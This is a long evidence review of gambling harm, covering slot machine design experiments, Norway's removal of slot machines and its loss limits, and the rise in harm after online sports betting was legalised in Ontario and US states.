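Speed also affects people without gambling problems. Harris, Gous and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal, and Dissociative Experience*, had 50 regular gamblers play a simulated machine whose spin button sometimes turned red to signal that they should not press it. The gamblers held back 86.7% of the time when rounds took 4.5 seconds, but only 75.5% at 3 seconds and 65.8% at 1.5 seconds. They rated their own self-control about the same at every speed, so they seem not to have noticed the change. However, the task tested only whether they could hold back a button press, which is very different from being able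 to stop playing and go home.

Adding a pause affects players differently from slowing the game. Harris and colleagues tested a version with a 1.5-second spin followed by a 3-second pause, so each round lasted 4.5 seconds, as on the slow machine. Players held back only 74.5% of the time, 12 percentage points less than on the slow machine. A rule that sets only the time between bets may therefore have different effects depending on how designers fill that time.

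Practice also makes people play faster. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* describes an experiment in which 60 students who had never played slot machines played faster and varied their bets less over three sessions. Fast play among regular gamblers can therefore be a result of gambling a lot, as well as a possible cause of it.

### Losses that sound like wins

Experiments have found a more consistent effect of disguised losses on what players believe. *Cue the sad trombone* (Myles, Bennett and Newall, 2026) summarises randomised experiments in which people overestimated how often they had won when a game included disguised losses, but were fairly accurate when it did not. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* found that winning sounds after disguised losses made players overestimate their wins even more.

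Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour to Show That Negative Sounds Can Reveal the True Nature...*, played the same negative sound after disguised losses and plain losses, and measured how long players waited before the next round. Players usually wait longer after a win. With the negative sound, they responded to disguised losses less like wins and more like losses. Removing the sound may not be enough, since Myles and colleagues cite an experiment in which this reduced players' errors only slightly, and not significantly.

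Losses disguised as wins, in which a bet returns some money but less than the stake, are common in commercial games. Myles and colleagues placed 1,904 bets on 26 popular British online slots in early 2024, and had 197 disguised losses and 203 wins. Britain had already banned games from celebrating such losses, but 17 of the 26 still used sounds associated with winning. Myles and colleagues also cite records of real gambling in which people were more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after a plain one. Mistaking these losses for wins could therefore prolong play, but this does not establish that it leads to a gambling disorder.

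### Playing to keep playing

Some heavy players care little about winning. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent 15 years studying machine gambling in Las Vegas, including at casinos, industry conventions and Gamblers Anonymous meetings, according to The New Republic. *Addiction by Design* (Schüll, 2012) describes a trance-like state that players call the machine zone, in which worries, other people and their own bodies fade from awareness. Mollie, a hotel worker Schüll met, spent whole paychecks on video poker in two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. She told Schüll that her aim was "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters", as MIT News reports.

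For a player like Mollie, a win is useful because it pays for more play. Losing may not discourage her until the money runs out, and any pause is unwelcome because it lets her worries return. A fast game with small, frequent returns could therefore appeal to her more than a slow one with a large prize, and correcting her beliefs about the odds might do little to change how she plays.

Schüll's fieldwork is strong evidence of what compulsive play is like for some people, but it cannot establish how common the experience is or whether speed produces it. Harris and colleagues found that players reported less dissociation, the feeling of being in a trance or losing track of time, on the fastest machine than on the slowest (6.48 and 9.76 on a scale from 5 to 25), the reverse of what Schüll's account might suggest. This is evidence against the idea that speed alone produces dissociation, but the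 players were not problem gamblers and had to watch for red buttons during short sessions, so heavy players in a casino may respond differently.

Most people who play the same machines are not seriously harmed. Delfabbro, a psychologist at the University of Adelaide, and colleagues cite estimates that machines harm around one in five regular players. Severe problems are less common among players as a whole. In the telephone survey that compared Western Australia with the rest of the country, 17.3% of adults outside Western Australia had played machines in the past year, and about 1.3% of all adults outside the state scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index. Even if all of those high scorers played machines, they would make up only about 7.5% of machine players.

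*A Critical Examination of the Link Between Gaming Machines and Gambling-Related Harm* (2013) argues against searching for the "addictive" qualities of any one product, because people come to harm in different ways. Some gamble too much and chase their losses without being addicted, while others gamble to escape distress or become dependent. This is a good reason not to treat Mollie as the typical machine player, but it doesn't show that the machines are harmless. A product can cause serious harm even if most of its users escape it, just as most smokers never get lung cancer. Schüll herself describes addiction as a relationship between a person and an activity.

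The evidence that speed contributes to harm is strongest for people who already have gambling problems. Anyone who keeps the same stake and plays for the same length of time loses more on a faster machine, and people with gambling problems are the least likely to stop. Even for them, the experiments have not shown that slowing a machine by a second or two reduces losses. Among people without gambling problems, speed makes games more exciting and impulses harder to control. It is uncertain whether speed also causes some of them to develop a gambling disorder, because the experiments lasted hours at most and the evidence on onset comes from patients' memories.

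## Norway's removal and replacement of its slot machines

Norway restricted gambling machines far more than South Australia, which cut the number of its machines by 15%. The Norwegian government removed every slot machine outside bingo halls, then allowed a much smaller number of new machines with a compulsory limit on how much each person could lose.

In 2001, more than 100 private companies ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway, in places such as grocery stores, shopping centres and bus stations. As more people sought help for gambling problems, the government decided to give the state-owned company Norsk Tipping a monopoly on gambling machines, according to Engebø and colleagues. The private companies challenged the decision in court. From 1 July 2006, while the case was under way, the government barred the machines from taking banknotes, so players could use only coins. The government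 then won in the Supreme Court, and the last machines were removed at the end of June 2007.

Norsk Tipping installed its replacements, called Multix terminals, mainly from 2009. There were about a fifth as many terminals as there had been slot machines. Players have to use a personal card, so the company knows how much each person has lost. Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022*, a report on a national gambling survey, add that the terminals limit daily and monthly losses and pay winnings straight into the player's account.

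### The banknote ban

The ban on banknotes left every slot machine in place but made it more laborious to keep putting money in. In *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, Hansen and Rossow (2010) studied the effect on teenagers using school surveys from 2004, 2005 and 2006, each covering about 20,000 pupils aged 13 to 19. Gambling did not change significantly between the first two surveys. After the ban, pupils played slot machines 20% less often, and the share who played them frequently fell by 26%. The share with gambling problems, as measured by an adolescent version of the South Oaks Gambling Screen, fell by 20%. Pupils also gambled 10% less often overall, so they did not offset the drop in slot machine play with other games.

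The lack of change from 2004 to 2005 makes it less likely that gambling was already falling before the ban on banknotes. But one year is a short baseline, and the study had no comparison group of pupils whose local machines still took banknotes. Norwegians were also debating gambling addiction at the time, which may have put some teenagers off gambling.

Spending on the machines fell too. According to Pallesen and colleagues, players bet a total of 27.7 billion kroner in 2005, including winnings they bet again. The total for 2007, when the machines operated only until the end of June, was 10.4 billion, about a quarter less than in an average six months of 2005. Some of that drop may have occurred because companies removed machines before the deadline.

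### After the machines had gone

*Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) reports on a panel of 1,293 adult former machine players who answered questions twice during 2007. After the ban, fewer of them gambled, those who did gambled less often, and they had fewer gambling problems. Even the most active machine players and those at risk of problems were less likely to gamble. There was no sign that people replaced the machines with other games or that an illegal market in machines had emerged. Other gambling also declined, perhaps because playing machines had encouraged people to try other games.

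Both rounds of the panel took place in the same year, so it cannot show whether the change lasted. People chosen because they play machines also tend to play less when surveyed again, even without a ban, because some were first surveyed during a period of unusually heavy play.

A 2009 follow-up by the research institute SINTEF, *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban*, had more mixed results. SINTEF found that about half of slot machine users had greatly reduced their gambling or stopped, while the other half gambled as much as before or more. "Half" is a very rough figure because it comes from telephone interviews with only 48 gamblers, 29 of whom said they had a gambling problem.

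SINTEF also surveyed the general population before and after the slot machine ban and found no significant change in problem gambling. This is weak evidence that the ban failed, because the first survey took place in early 2007, after the banknote ban had already reduced play. Also, only 0.7% of its 3,482 respondents, about 24 people, had gambling problems, which is too few to reliably detect even a one-third fall by comparing two such surveys.

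The longest series comes from Engebø and colleagues, who combined telephone surveys from 2005 to 2018 covering 28,251 people aged 15 and over. The table shows their model's estimates of the share of people who had played each type of game in the past 12 months.

| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or Multix terminals | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
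| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Machine play nearly disappeared and did not recover when the terminals arrived. Engebø and colleagues attribute this to fewer terminals, stricter rules on where they could be placed and the compulsory card. Norway introduced these changes and the loss limit together, so no one can tell which of them kept players away.

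The ban is a less certain explanation for the fall in gambling overall. Across the whole period, 92.5% of people who played slot machines or terminals also gambled in other ways. If machine players had given up only the machines, overall gambling would have fallen by about 1.4 percentage points, but it fell by 5.8. Some players may have stopped gambling altogether, as the panel suggests. But gambling also fell in Sweden and Denmark, which had no such ban, although the Swedish decline was more gradual and gambling rose in Finland.

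The telephone surveys had response rates of only 10% in June 2010 and 4% in an identical survey in June 2020. They also had no control group, since the ban applied to the whole country. These weaknesses could hardly explain a fall in machine play from 18.7% to 1.5%, but could easily account for a rise in foreign play from 3.6% to 4.2%.

### How much gambling moved elsewhere

Substitution appears small when measured by the number of players. Between the first two periods, machine play fell by 17.2 percentage points, while play in bingo halls, on foreign websites and in online games rose by a combined 2.1 points. Even if all the additional players had come from the machines, they would make up only about an eighth of the fall, and this is an overestimate because some are counted in more than one category. The rise in play on foreign websites was statistically significant in the most detailed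 version of the model but not in the simplest.

Counting players can miss a small group who gamble heavily, so it helps to look at losses too. Norwegians lost 11.7 billion kroner on gambling in 2005 and 7.9 billion in 2008. Slot machines took 45% of the 2005 total, or about 5.3 billion kroner. Losses on everything else must have risen by about 1.5 billion, which is 28% of what the machines had taken. Inflation and ordinary growth in other games probably explain part of that rise, so 28% is more likely to overstate substitution among the games in these totals than to understate it. Most of the money previously lost on the machines did not go to other games, but the shift was probably larger than one would estimate from the number of players.

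People bet 1.7 billion kroner in commercial bingo in 2005, 4.0 billion in 2008 and 5.1 billion in 2009. The number of players rose more steeply among women than men. Bingo halls could still legally offer machines similar to the old slot machines. The government removed these machines in 2010, and Norsk Tipping replaced them from 2011 with terminals that also have loss limits.

### Who had gambling problems afterwards

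Calls to the national gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, a drop of almost 70%. That is about twice the percentage fall in gambling losses, as we would expect under the total consumption model if the heaviest gamblers cut back most. The number of calls also depends on how well known the helpline is, but a drop this large is hard to explain without a fall in problems with slot machines.

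The people who sought treatment also changed. *After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013) covers 99 patients, 83 of them men, who came to a Bergen clinic for gambling addiction between October 2006 and October 2009. Patients who came after the ban were younger on average, and more of them were highly educated, married and in regular work. They mostly gambled on the internet or on a sports betting game called Odds. They also had more severe problems, including heavier drinking and more suicidal thoughts and attempts.

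The make-up of a clinic's patients can change without anyone new coming to harm, so this shift doesn't prove that the ban drove a new group of people into gambling addiction. Suppose a clinic treats 80 machine players and 20 online gamblers a year. If a ban cuts the machine players to 20 and the number of online gamblers stays the same, online gamblers go from 20% of patients to 50%, and the typical patient becomes younger and better educated. The fall in helpline calls fits this explanation. The ban seems to have helped many people whose main problem was slot machines, but done little for people who bet online.

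The compulsory card later let researchers study machine players without relying on their memories, a major weakness of the clinic studies in the previous section. *Telescoping and Gender Differences in High-Risk Gambling* (Syvertsen, Leino and colleagues, 2022) tracked 184,113 Multix customers from March 2013 to December 2018 and measured how long each took to first reach a loss limit. Women started at an older age than men, 46 on average compared with 40, but reached a limit sooner, after a median of 46 months compared with 55. Among customers of the same age who had not yet reached a limit, women were about 22% more likely than men to reach one at any given time.

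This supports the finding from Brazil that women progress faster, and the sample is far larger than in any of the clinic studies. But reaching a limit once in four years indicates heavy spending, not a gambling disorder. The cards also recorded only play on these terminals, so a customer's first recorded game could have come after years of playing the old slot machines.

### Compulsory loss limits online

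In January 2014 Norsk Tipping opened an online casino, partly to attract people who were using foreign sites. At first a customer could lose up to 10,000 kroner a month there. The company lowered the limit to 7,500 kroner in December 2020 and to 5,000 in September 2021. Since October 2016, customers have also had a limit of 20,000 kroner a month across all the company's games.

How well a loss limit works depends on how a company counts winnings. Norsk Rikstoto, which has the monopoly on horse betting, set a maximum loss of 20,000 kroner a month in 2021 but lets customers add their winnings from the past 365 days to their limit. Someone who wins a large sum can therefore keep betting heavily for a long time. *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), a report by the gambling regulator Lotteritilsynet, found that 97% of the company's high-risk customers had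 turned this option on. A technical fault also let 806 customers exceed their limits between December 2022 and September 2025, and the regulator fined the company 6 million kroner.

The limits do not apply to foreign casinos, and the helpline's records suggest that this matters. In 2025, online casino games were the main or only problem in 422 first-time calls. Of these, 273 concerned only foreign companies, 15 concerned only Norsk Tipping, and 110 concerned both. Yet Norsk Tipping's casino had about 400,000 customers in 2025, while the regulator estimates that 115,000 adults used foreign gambling sites of any kind. Only two calls that year were mainly about Multix terminals.

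One explanation is that the limits keep most of Norsk Tipping's customers from losing enough to need help. Another is that people who are losing control reach the limit and carry on at a foreign casino, which would explain many of the 110 calls about both. Each explanation is probably partly true. A limit can protect people who would otherwise drift into heavy losses while doing much less for someone determined to continue.

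Players lost 1.9 billion kroner on Norsk Tipping's online casino, bingo and scratch games in 2025, much less than the roughly 5.3 billion lost on slot machines 20 years earlier, even before adjusting for inflation. But the casino's customer numbers have doubled since about 2020, and the regulator worries that this growth will lead to more gambling problems.

### Problem gambling since the ban

National surveys have measured gambling problems with the Problem Gambling Severity Index since 2005. The table combines moderate-risk and problem gamblers, meaning everyone who scored 3 or more.

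| Year | Scored 3 or more | Gambling machines at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.5% | Slot machines taking banknotes |
| 2007 | 4.3% | Coins only, then removal |
| 2008 | 3.6% | Almost none outside bingo halls |
| 2010 | 4.4% | Multix terminals spreading |
| 2013 | 3.0% | Multix terminals in wide use |
| 2015 | 3.2% | Multix terminals in wide use |
| 2019 | 4.5% | Multix use falling |
| 2022 | 2.9% | Multix use low |

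The samples and methods varied, so small differences mean little. The fall from 2005 to 2008 is consistent with the removal of the machines, and together with the school surveys and helpline figures it is good evidence that the reform reduced harm. But the machines cannot explain why gambling problems increased between 2015 and 2019, when the amount that people bet on Multix terminals roughly halved. Engebø and colleagues mention riskier games and gambling on mobile phones as possible causes. The share of gamblers who played on a phone rose from 17.0% to 48.7% over those four years.

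For the latest national survey, in autumn 2022, Pallesen and colleagues invited 30,000 people aged 16 to 74, and 26.0% of those eligible took part, giving 7,386 valid answers. They classed 0.6% of the population as problem gamblers and 2.3% as moderate-risk gamblers. A motion by members of the Norwegian parliament cites estimates that the number of problem gamblers fell from 55,000 in 2019 to 23,000 in 2022, about the same as in 2015. The fall may therefore partly reflect an unusually high figure in 2019.

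According to Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*, Ståle Pallesen, who led the survey, told the Norwegian newspaper VG that possible reasons for the fall were less gambling advertising, tighter restrictions on payments, and a debt register that Norway introduced in 2019.

The advertising ban, which took effect in 2021, made it harder for foreign companies to reach Norwegians through television. People reported seeing less gambling advertising in 2022 than in 2019, but the ban is unlikely to be the only reason, because they also reported seeing less in newspapers and shops, which a broadcasting rule does not cover. People with gambling problems saw more advertising than others, but that could be because they spent more time where gambling companies advertise.

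Norway also prohibits banks from handling payments to and from unlicensed gambling companies, a rule that became more effective in 2019. Lotteritilsynet considers it probably the most effective measure so far in moving gamblers to the two state-approved companies, because it led many payment firms and gambling companies to leave the Norwegian market. Lotteritilsynet is judging where people gamble rather than how many are harmed, but the rule could plausibly reduce harm too, since a person who can't get money to a foreign casino has to stop or use a site with a loss limit.

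Norsk Tipping also halved the limit at its own online casino between the two surveys, and Norsk Rikstoto introduced its maximum. With so many changes in three years and no comparison group, the surveys cannot separate their effects. Payment blocking is more likely than the advertising ban to have helped, but neither explains the decline after 2005, when the machine reform was the main change.

The improvement since 2019 appears not to have lasted. *Handlingsplan mot speleproblem*, the culture ministry's action plan for 2026 to 2029 (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet), notes that later figures from Norsk Tipping show some increase in problem gambling, especially among young men. First-time calls about gambling rose by 44% in 2025, from 439 to 630, and the national helpline attributes nearly all of the increase to online casino games (Hjelpelinja, 2026). In *Kasinobølge bekymrer ekspertene*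 (Johnsen, 2026), a treatment provider says that people seek help soon after turning 18, the legal age for gambling, so they must have started earlier.

It is unclear whether foreign gambling is growing. In quarterly surveys by the regulator, Lotteritilsynet, the share of adults using foreign sites fell from 3.8% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, but in its half-yearly surveys the share fell only from 4.5% to 4.4%. Vikan (2026) reports in *Kulturministeren om Curaçao-avsløringer* that more money is going to foreign companies despite the restrictions. Lotteritilsynet estimates these companies' Norwegian revenue at 1.7 to 2.1 billion kroner in 2025, well above its estimate for 2024, but it changed its method and does not conclude that the market grew. Fewer customers could also be losing more money each.

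Foreign casinos can still reach people who have had gambling problems. More than 100 people with a gambling addiction told the broadcaster NRK how companies contact them (Krüger, 2026, *Slik lokker spillselskapene problemspillerne tilbake*). Since 2025 the regulator has ordered internet providers to block unlicensed gambling sites, 238 of them by March 2026. The government has asked the regulator to report by 31 March 2027 on whether blocking works (Evans, 2026, *Norway to assess impact of blocking unlicensed gambling websites*). The action plan promises a new national survey by 2029.

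## Online sports betting in Ontario and the United States

Ontario and most American states were making it easier to bet while Norway was limiting what people could lose. Canada legalised bets on single sporting events in August 2021, and in April 2022 Ontario became the first province to let private companies run regulated gambling sites, according to the University of Toronto's *Emergency room visits for gambling disorders doubled following expansion of online market*. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against sports betting in 2018. The number of states with legal online sports betting then grew from one to 31, according to Dolan's *Is legal online sports betting tied to rising anxiety and depression treatment?* (2026). By 2026, about 27% of American adults and just over half of men under 50 had an account.

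Nearly all of the growth in betting happened online. Americans bet $4.9 billion on sports in 2017 and $121.1 billion in 2023, and placed 94% of the 2023 bets online, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). That leaves about $7 billion bet in person in 2023.

### What the phone changed

Unlike a betting shop, a phone lets people bet anywhere and at any hour. *Gambling and Substance Use*, a study of American sports betting laws, argues that online betting lowers the cost of gambling and attracts younger men. *Gambling Progression in Young Adults Following Online Casino-Gambling Legalization in Switzerland* notes that people who gamble alone on a phone face less scrutiny from others, and that digital payments may make it harder to notice how much they have lost.

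Betting apps store payment details, so a customer can add money in seconds and bet any winnings immediately. By contrast, Norway's ban on banknotes made it slower to pay for slot machines, and teenagers played them less. An app also gives the company a record of each customer's bets. Unlike a shop that takes cash from strangers, the company can use that record to offer a bonus to someone who has just lost money or has not bet for a week.

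The phone also made it harder to stop. Someone who bets on the winner of a match waits hours for the result, but in-play betting lets people bet during the match on things such as who will win the next point. Suppose a company keeps 5% of the money bet, on average. A person who bets $20 on the winner of a three-hour match loses $1 on average. If they instead bet $20 on each of 40 moments in the match, they bet $800 and lose $40 on average, with a result every four and a half minutes. Results come much more slowly than on a slot machine, but another match is usually about to start somewhere.

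Dolan mentions an earlier study that linked betting on a phone, rather than a computer, to more impulsive bets and greater short-term harm. Impulsive people may prefer phones, so comparing bettors cannot show how much harm the phone causes, and changes in the law provide better evidence.

### Emergency visits in Ontario

In a 2026 study in the *American Journal of Preventive Medicine*, Ryan Forrest of the University of Toronto and colleagues counted visits to Ontario emergency departments from 2012 to 2025 in which staff had recorded a gambling disorder as the main reason or a contributing one. They found 952 visits by 757 people, almost three-quarters of them male.

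The researchers projected how many visits there would normally have been and compared this expected number with the number that occurred after the law changed (Semuels, 2026, *Gambling Is Sending More People to the ER*). The table shows the gap at the end of the study. The overall figure comes from Alhmidi (2026), *ER visits for gambling rise in Ontario since expansion of online betting*, and the others come from the University of Toronto.

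| Group | Visits compared with expected | Visits for every 10 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99% higher | 20 |
| Males aged 10 to 29 | 154% higher | 25 |
| Males aged 30 to 44 | 116% higher | 22 |
| Females | No change | 10 |

These visits are very rare, averaging about 70 a year over the whole period, or roughly one for every 200,000 residents. A doubling therefore probably means fewer than 100 additional visits a year. By comparison, Ontarians had 2.6 million accounts with the province's gambling sites in 2024. With so few visits, a few patients who return repeatedly can noticeably change the percentages for one age group.

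Emergency visits are still a useful warning sign because they capture severe cases. Almost a third led to a hospital admission, and more than 70% involved another mental health condition or heavy substance use. Forrest told Semuels that the data don't include financial distress, family problems and worsening mental health that don't lead to an emergency visit.

Daniel Myran, the study's senior author, says in *More Ontarians with gambling disorders are showing up in emergency departments* (Arsenych, 2026) that visits rose by about 7% every three months, with no immediate jump. A gradual rise is plausible if the new market was the cause, because the market itself took time to grow and people usually take time to run through their savings. But it is harder to attribute a gradual rise to a particular law than a sudden one, since other things were changing over the same years.

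Myran and colleagues also found a similar pattern in a much larger set of records, 37,087 gambling-related contacts with ConnexOntario, the province's helpline. According to Scimex's *Online gambling changes in Canada linked to a huge increase*, contacts rose by 108% among men aged 25 to 44, and 76% of contacts after the 2022 expansion concerned online gambling. Global News reports that rates had been stable before the policy changes.

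The helpline study also helps to separate the effect of online access from that of the private market. Ontario already had a government gambling site, PlayOLG. Among males aged 15 to 24, the researchers estimated that helpline contacts were 144% higher than they would have been without private companies, and 338% higher than without either private companies or PlayOLG. These estimates imply that PlayOLG alone had raised contacts by about 80%. That figure is less certain than the others because it depends on projecting the trend before PlayOLG many years forward. But it suggests that harm began to rise before private companies entered the market.

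### Treatment for depression and anxiety

American states legalised betting in different years, so researchers can make a stronger comparison there than in Ontario. They can measure how much an outcome changed in states that had just legalised betting and subtract the change over the same years in states that had not. If treatment for depression rose by 15% in the first group and 10% in the second, legalisation would account for about 5 percentage points of the increase. This method removes the effect of national trends, provided the two groups of states would otherwise have changed in the same way.

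Benjamin Westermeyer, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues used it in a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. They compared 22 states that legalised online sports betting between 2018 and 2022 with 13 that had no legal sports betting of any kind by the end of 2023. They analysed insurance claims from 2016 to 2023 for adults aged 18 to 64 with health coverage through an employer. The sample included nearly 62 million person-years, each equal to one person covered for one year.

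After online sports betting was legalised, more people had prescriptions and outpatient visits for depression and anxiety. The increase reached 7.2% on one measure, according to *Johns Hopkins Study Ties Legal Online Sports Betting to Up to 7.2%* (Tupikova, 2026). The increase grew over several years and was most consistent among men. Emergency visits and hospital stays for these conditions did not change significantly.

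A modest percentage increase can mean many more patients when a condition is common. If 100,000 in a million adults were already receiving treatment, a 7.2% increase would add 7,200 patients, far more than the additional emergency visits in all of Ontario. Some of these patients may not gamble, since a gambler's losses also affect their partner and family.

The lack of change in emergency visits is compatible with the Ontario result. Forrest and colleagues counted visits for gambling disorder, while the American researchers counted visits for depression and anxiety. Visits for depression and anxiety are so much more common that even a doubling of gambling cases could be too small to detect among them.

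The study probably misses some of the worst harm. Someone who loses their job because of gambling may also lose their employer's insurance and drop out of the data. The data also exclude people who have no insurance and people who have public insurance for those on low incomes.

Earlier evidence on mental health was mixed. Dolan describes survey research in which, after legalisation, men in their early 30s reported worse mental health, men aged 18 to 24 reported better mental health, and women showed no significant change. Hamilton College describes research by the economists Cody Couture, Jeffrey Cross and Stephen Wu, who used a large national health survey and also found that the effect differed between groups. Young men may enjoy betting before their losses build up, which would explain the difference between the age groups, but the surveys do not test this. Insurance claims have the advantage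 of recording treatment rather than how people say they feel, but they depend on who decides to see a doctor.

### Diagnoses of gambling disorder

Bartelt, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Gambling Disorder Diagnoses Have Risen More Than 60%*, tracked diagnoses of gambling disorder in the medical records of more than 197 million American adults. In states that have legalised sports betting, the rate rose by about 61%, from 3.0 per 100,000 patients in the first quarter of 2018 to 4.8 in the first quarter of 2026. In the other states it fell by 29%, from 3.1 to 2.2. Across all states, the rate more than doubled among people aged 18 to 29, although it was still highest among those aged 30 to 49. Unlike in Ontario, the rate rose among women as well as men.

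The two groups of states started with almost the same rate of diagnosed gambling disorder, and the rate later became higher in the states that legalised. This is weaker evidence that legalisation increased gambling disorder than it looks, because diagnoses rose in the legalising states at roughly the same time, regardless of when each state changed its law. If legalisation were the main cause, a state that legalised in 2019 should have seen its rate rise years before one that legalised in 2023.

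Bartelt and colleagues suggest that prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade on the outcomes of events, including sports, could be part of the explanation. State gambling regulators do not control these sites. But people can use them in every state, so they do not explain why diagnoses fell where sports betting remained illegal. Some of the early rise in states that legalised late might be due to national advertising, betting across state borders or greater awareness among doctors there. The study is good evidence that the two groups of states diverged, but weak evidence that legalisation caused all of the gap.

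These rates are also far below the prevalence of problem gambling in surveys, because most people with a gambling problem are never diagnosed. A small change in how often doctors ask about gambling could therefore produce the rise from 3.0 to 4.8 per 100,000.

Surveys of the whole population avoid that problem, but their results conflict. In Maryland, the share of residents with disordered gambling rose from 4% to 5.7% after the state legalised mobile betting, according to the University of Maryland School of Medicine's *Disordering Gambling Rises in Maryland After Mobile Sports Betting Legalization*. The later survey had more than 3,600 respondents, but the study had no comparison state. In a statement to CBS News, Jeremy Kudon, who represents betting companies, pointed to state-sponsored studies in Connecticut and Indiana that found no increase after online betting became legal. His clients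 have an interest in that finding, but the studies are still evidence. Whole-population surveys can easily miss a rise among young men if problems in the rest of the population stay the same.

### Spending, savings and debt

Bank records show what people spend without relying on doctors or memory. Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur (2024), in *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling*, followed 717,724 gamblers for five years. They measured whether people started gambling after their state legalised online sports betting, and how many spent more than 1%, 5%, 10% or 15% of their income on it. People in 11 legalising states increased their gambling spending by 369%, according to Sports Law Expert's *Sports Betting Boom* (2025), which is equivalent to going from $10 a month to about $47.

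That percentage may not hold for the whole population. If the panel includes only people who gambled at some point in the five years, it leaves out people who did not gamble even after the new apps arrived. Some of the increase may also be spending that bank records did not show before, such as cash bets with an illegal bookmaker. Even so, Taylor and colleagues found that legalisation drew in new gamblers and caused more people to overspend.

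Economists have used similar comparisons between states to study household finances. *Sensible sports betting* (Sasaki, Cohen and Rose-Berman, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that legalisation is associated with lower savings and more financial distress, especially among young men. According to Dolan, studies of credit and banking data have also linked legalisation to rising household debt and more bank overdrafts. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, describes effects on credit scores, loans and bankruptcies that were worse for young men in low-income areas.

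Betting is more directly connected to debt than to depression, since a bettor who loses money has less to save. But bankruptcy can come years after heavy losses, so early studies may underestimate it. Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor who studies how governments regulate risks, told the Harvard Gazette that countries take five to seven years to fully recognise the damage from wider access to gambling. By that estimate, the full damage in states that legalised betting in 2022 will not be clear until 2027 at the earliest.

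Suicide is the most serious possible harm from legalised sports betting, and among the least certain. George Mason University's *Is legalized sports betting a safe bet?* (2026) reports research linking legalisation to suicide, with the effect concentrated among young, unmarried men, but says more evidence is needed on what this means for college students. Suicides are rare and have many causes, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of a betting law.

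Legalisation could still be worthwhile overall even if it harms some people. Dolan cites a 2026 economic analysis arguing that well-regulated legal sports betting produces a net benefit once the economic gains are included. This is compatible with everything above, because tax revenue and most bettors' enjoyment could outweigh losses that fall heavily on a few.

### Online betting compared with betting shops

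Many states allowed betting both in shops and on apps, so a study of legalisation in general can mix up their effects. The effects are easier to separate in Pennsylvania, where shops opened first. *U.S. Gambling Addiction Searches Soar With Legal Sports Betting* (Dotinga, 2025) reports that internet searches there for help with gambling addiction rose by 33% after the shops opened and by 61% after online betting began. *Legalized Sportsbooks Tied to More Searches for Gambling Addiction* (HealthDay, 2025) reports that the same research found larger increases in states that introduced online betting.

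This suggests that phones add to the harm shops cause, but searches are an indirect measure. A person might search because they are worried about a relative, or because an advertisement mentioned a helpline. The shops were also still open when online betting began, so part of the second increase could be a delayed effect of the first change.

*Let it Ride!*, a study in *Information Systems Research*, also examines offline and online legalisation separately. A state that wants legal betting but is worried about constant access could allow betting shops without allowing apps, and evidence from Pennsylvania suggests that this would do less harm. But the state would give up most of the tax revenue, since 94% of bets are online.

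### Other explanations

Advertising is the hardest explanation to separate from phone access. Both grew when private companies entered the market, and Myran told Global News that gambling marketing in Ontario had increased since then and was reaching young people. Betting companies also advertise on podcasts, and *Podcast advertising by online sports betting platforms and alcohol brands, 2024-2025* cites research linking exposure to gambling advertising with starting to gamble and with gambling problems. Advertising is part of availability, so the studies measure the combined effect of being able to bet anywhere and constantly seeing ads. An app without advertising would probably do less harm, but none of the studies shows how much less.

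Increased diagnosis is a less convincing explanation in Ontario. If doctors had become better at recognising gambling disorder, visits should have risen among women too, unless doctors had started asking only young men about gambling. Gambling sites tell customers to call ConnexOntario, which could explain the rise in helpline contacts. But Myran notes that these messages do not direct customers to emergency departments, where visits rose in the same way.

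The pandemic closed venues and left many people bored, anxious and lonely. *A portrait of online gambling* describes how all of Quebec's legal gambling venues shut, which gave people a reason to gamble online instead. Some may have developed lasting habits. However, Ontario's emergency visits were still rising in 2025, long after lockdowns ended. The pandemic also affected the American states that did not legalise betting, so it can explain the differences only if it had a greater effect on gambling or mental health in the states that legalised it.

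Many people already bet illegally or on foreign websites. According to Cardus, a Canadian think tank, Ontario's reform was partly meant to move these customers to sites with safeguards and taxes. Active accounts in the regulated market rose from about 2,160 to more than 7,300 per 100,000 people aged 15 or older, but some of those customers must have already had accounts elsewhere. Growth in legal betting therefore overstates growth in gambling. But switching does not explain the rise in harm, because emergency visits should have stayed the same or fallen if people had only moved from unregulated sites to safer ones.

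Wider access explains the whole pattern better than any of these other explanations. Alberta now provides a further test because it opened its online market to private companies on 13 July 2026, according to Policy Options. If opening the market caused Ontario's rise, gambling-related visits should start to rise among young men in Alberta but not in provinces that have kept private companies out.

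### Existing problems or new people

Some evidence suggests that online betting makes existing gambling problems worse. Researchers at McGill University studied people in treatment for gambling addiction in Quebec and found that those who gambled online had about a 15% higher rate of admissions. One of the researchers, Ovidiu Tatar, said relapse can be more likely online because people can gamble as soon as they feel the urge. Someone who has quit casinos can avoid them, but will probably still carry a phone. People with more severe problems may be more likely to gamble online, so the comparison does not prove that online gambling caused the additional admissions.

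Ontario's market figures are also consistent with heavier gambling. Scimex reports that accounts grew by 239% and the amount wagered by 654%, so the average wagered per account more than doubled. Existing customers may have bet more, or new customers may have been unusually heavy gamblers. The wagering totals include casino games. They also count winnings that people bet again, so they are much larger than what people lost.

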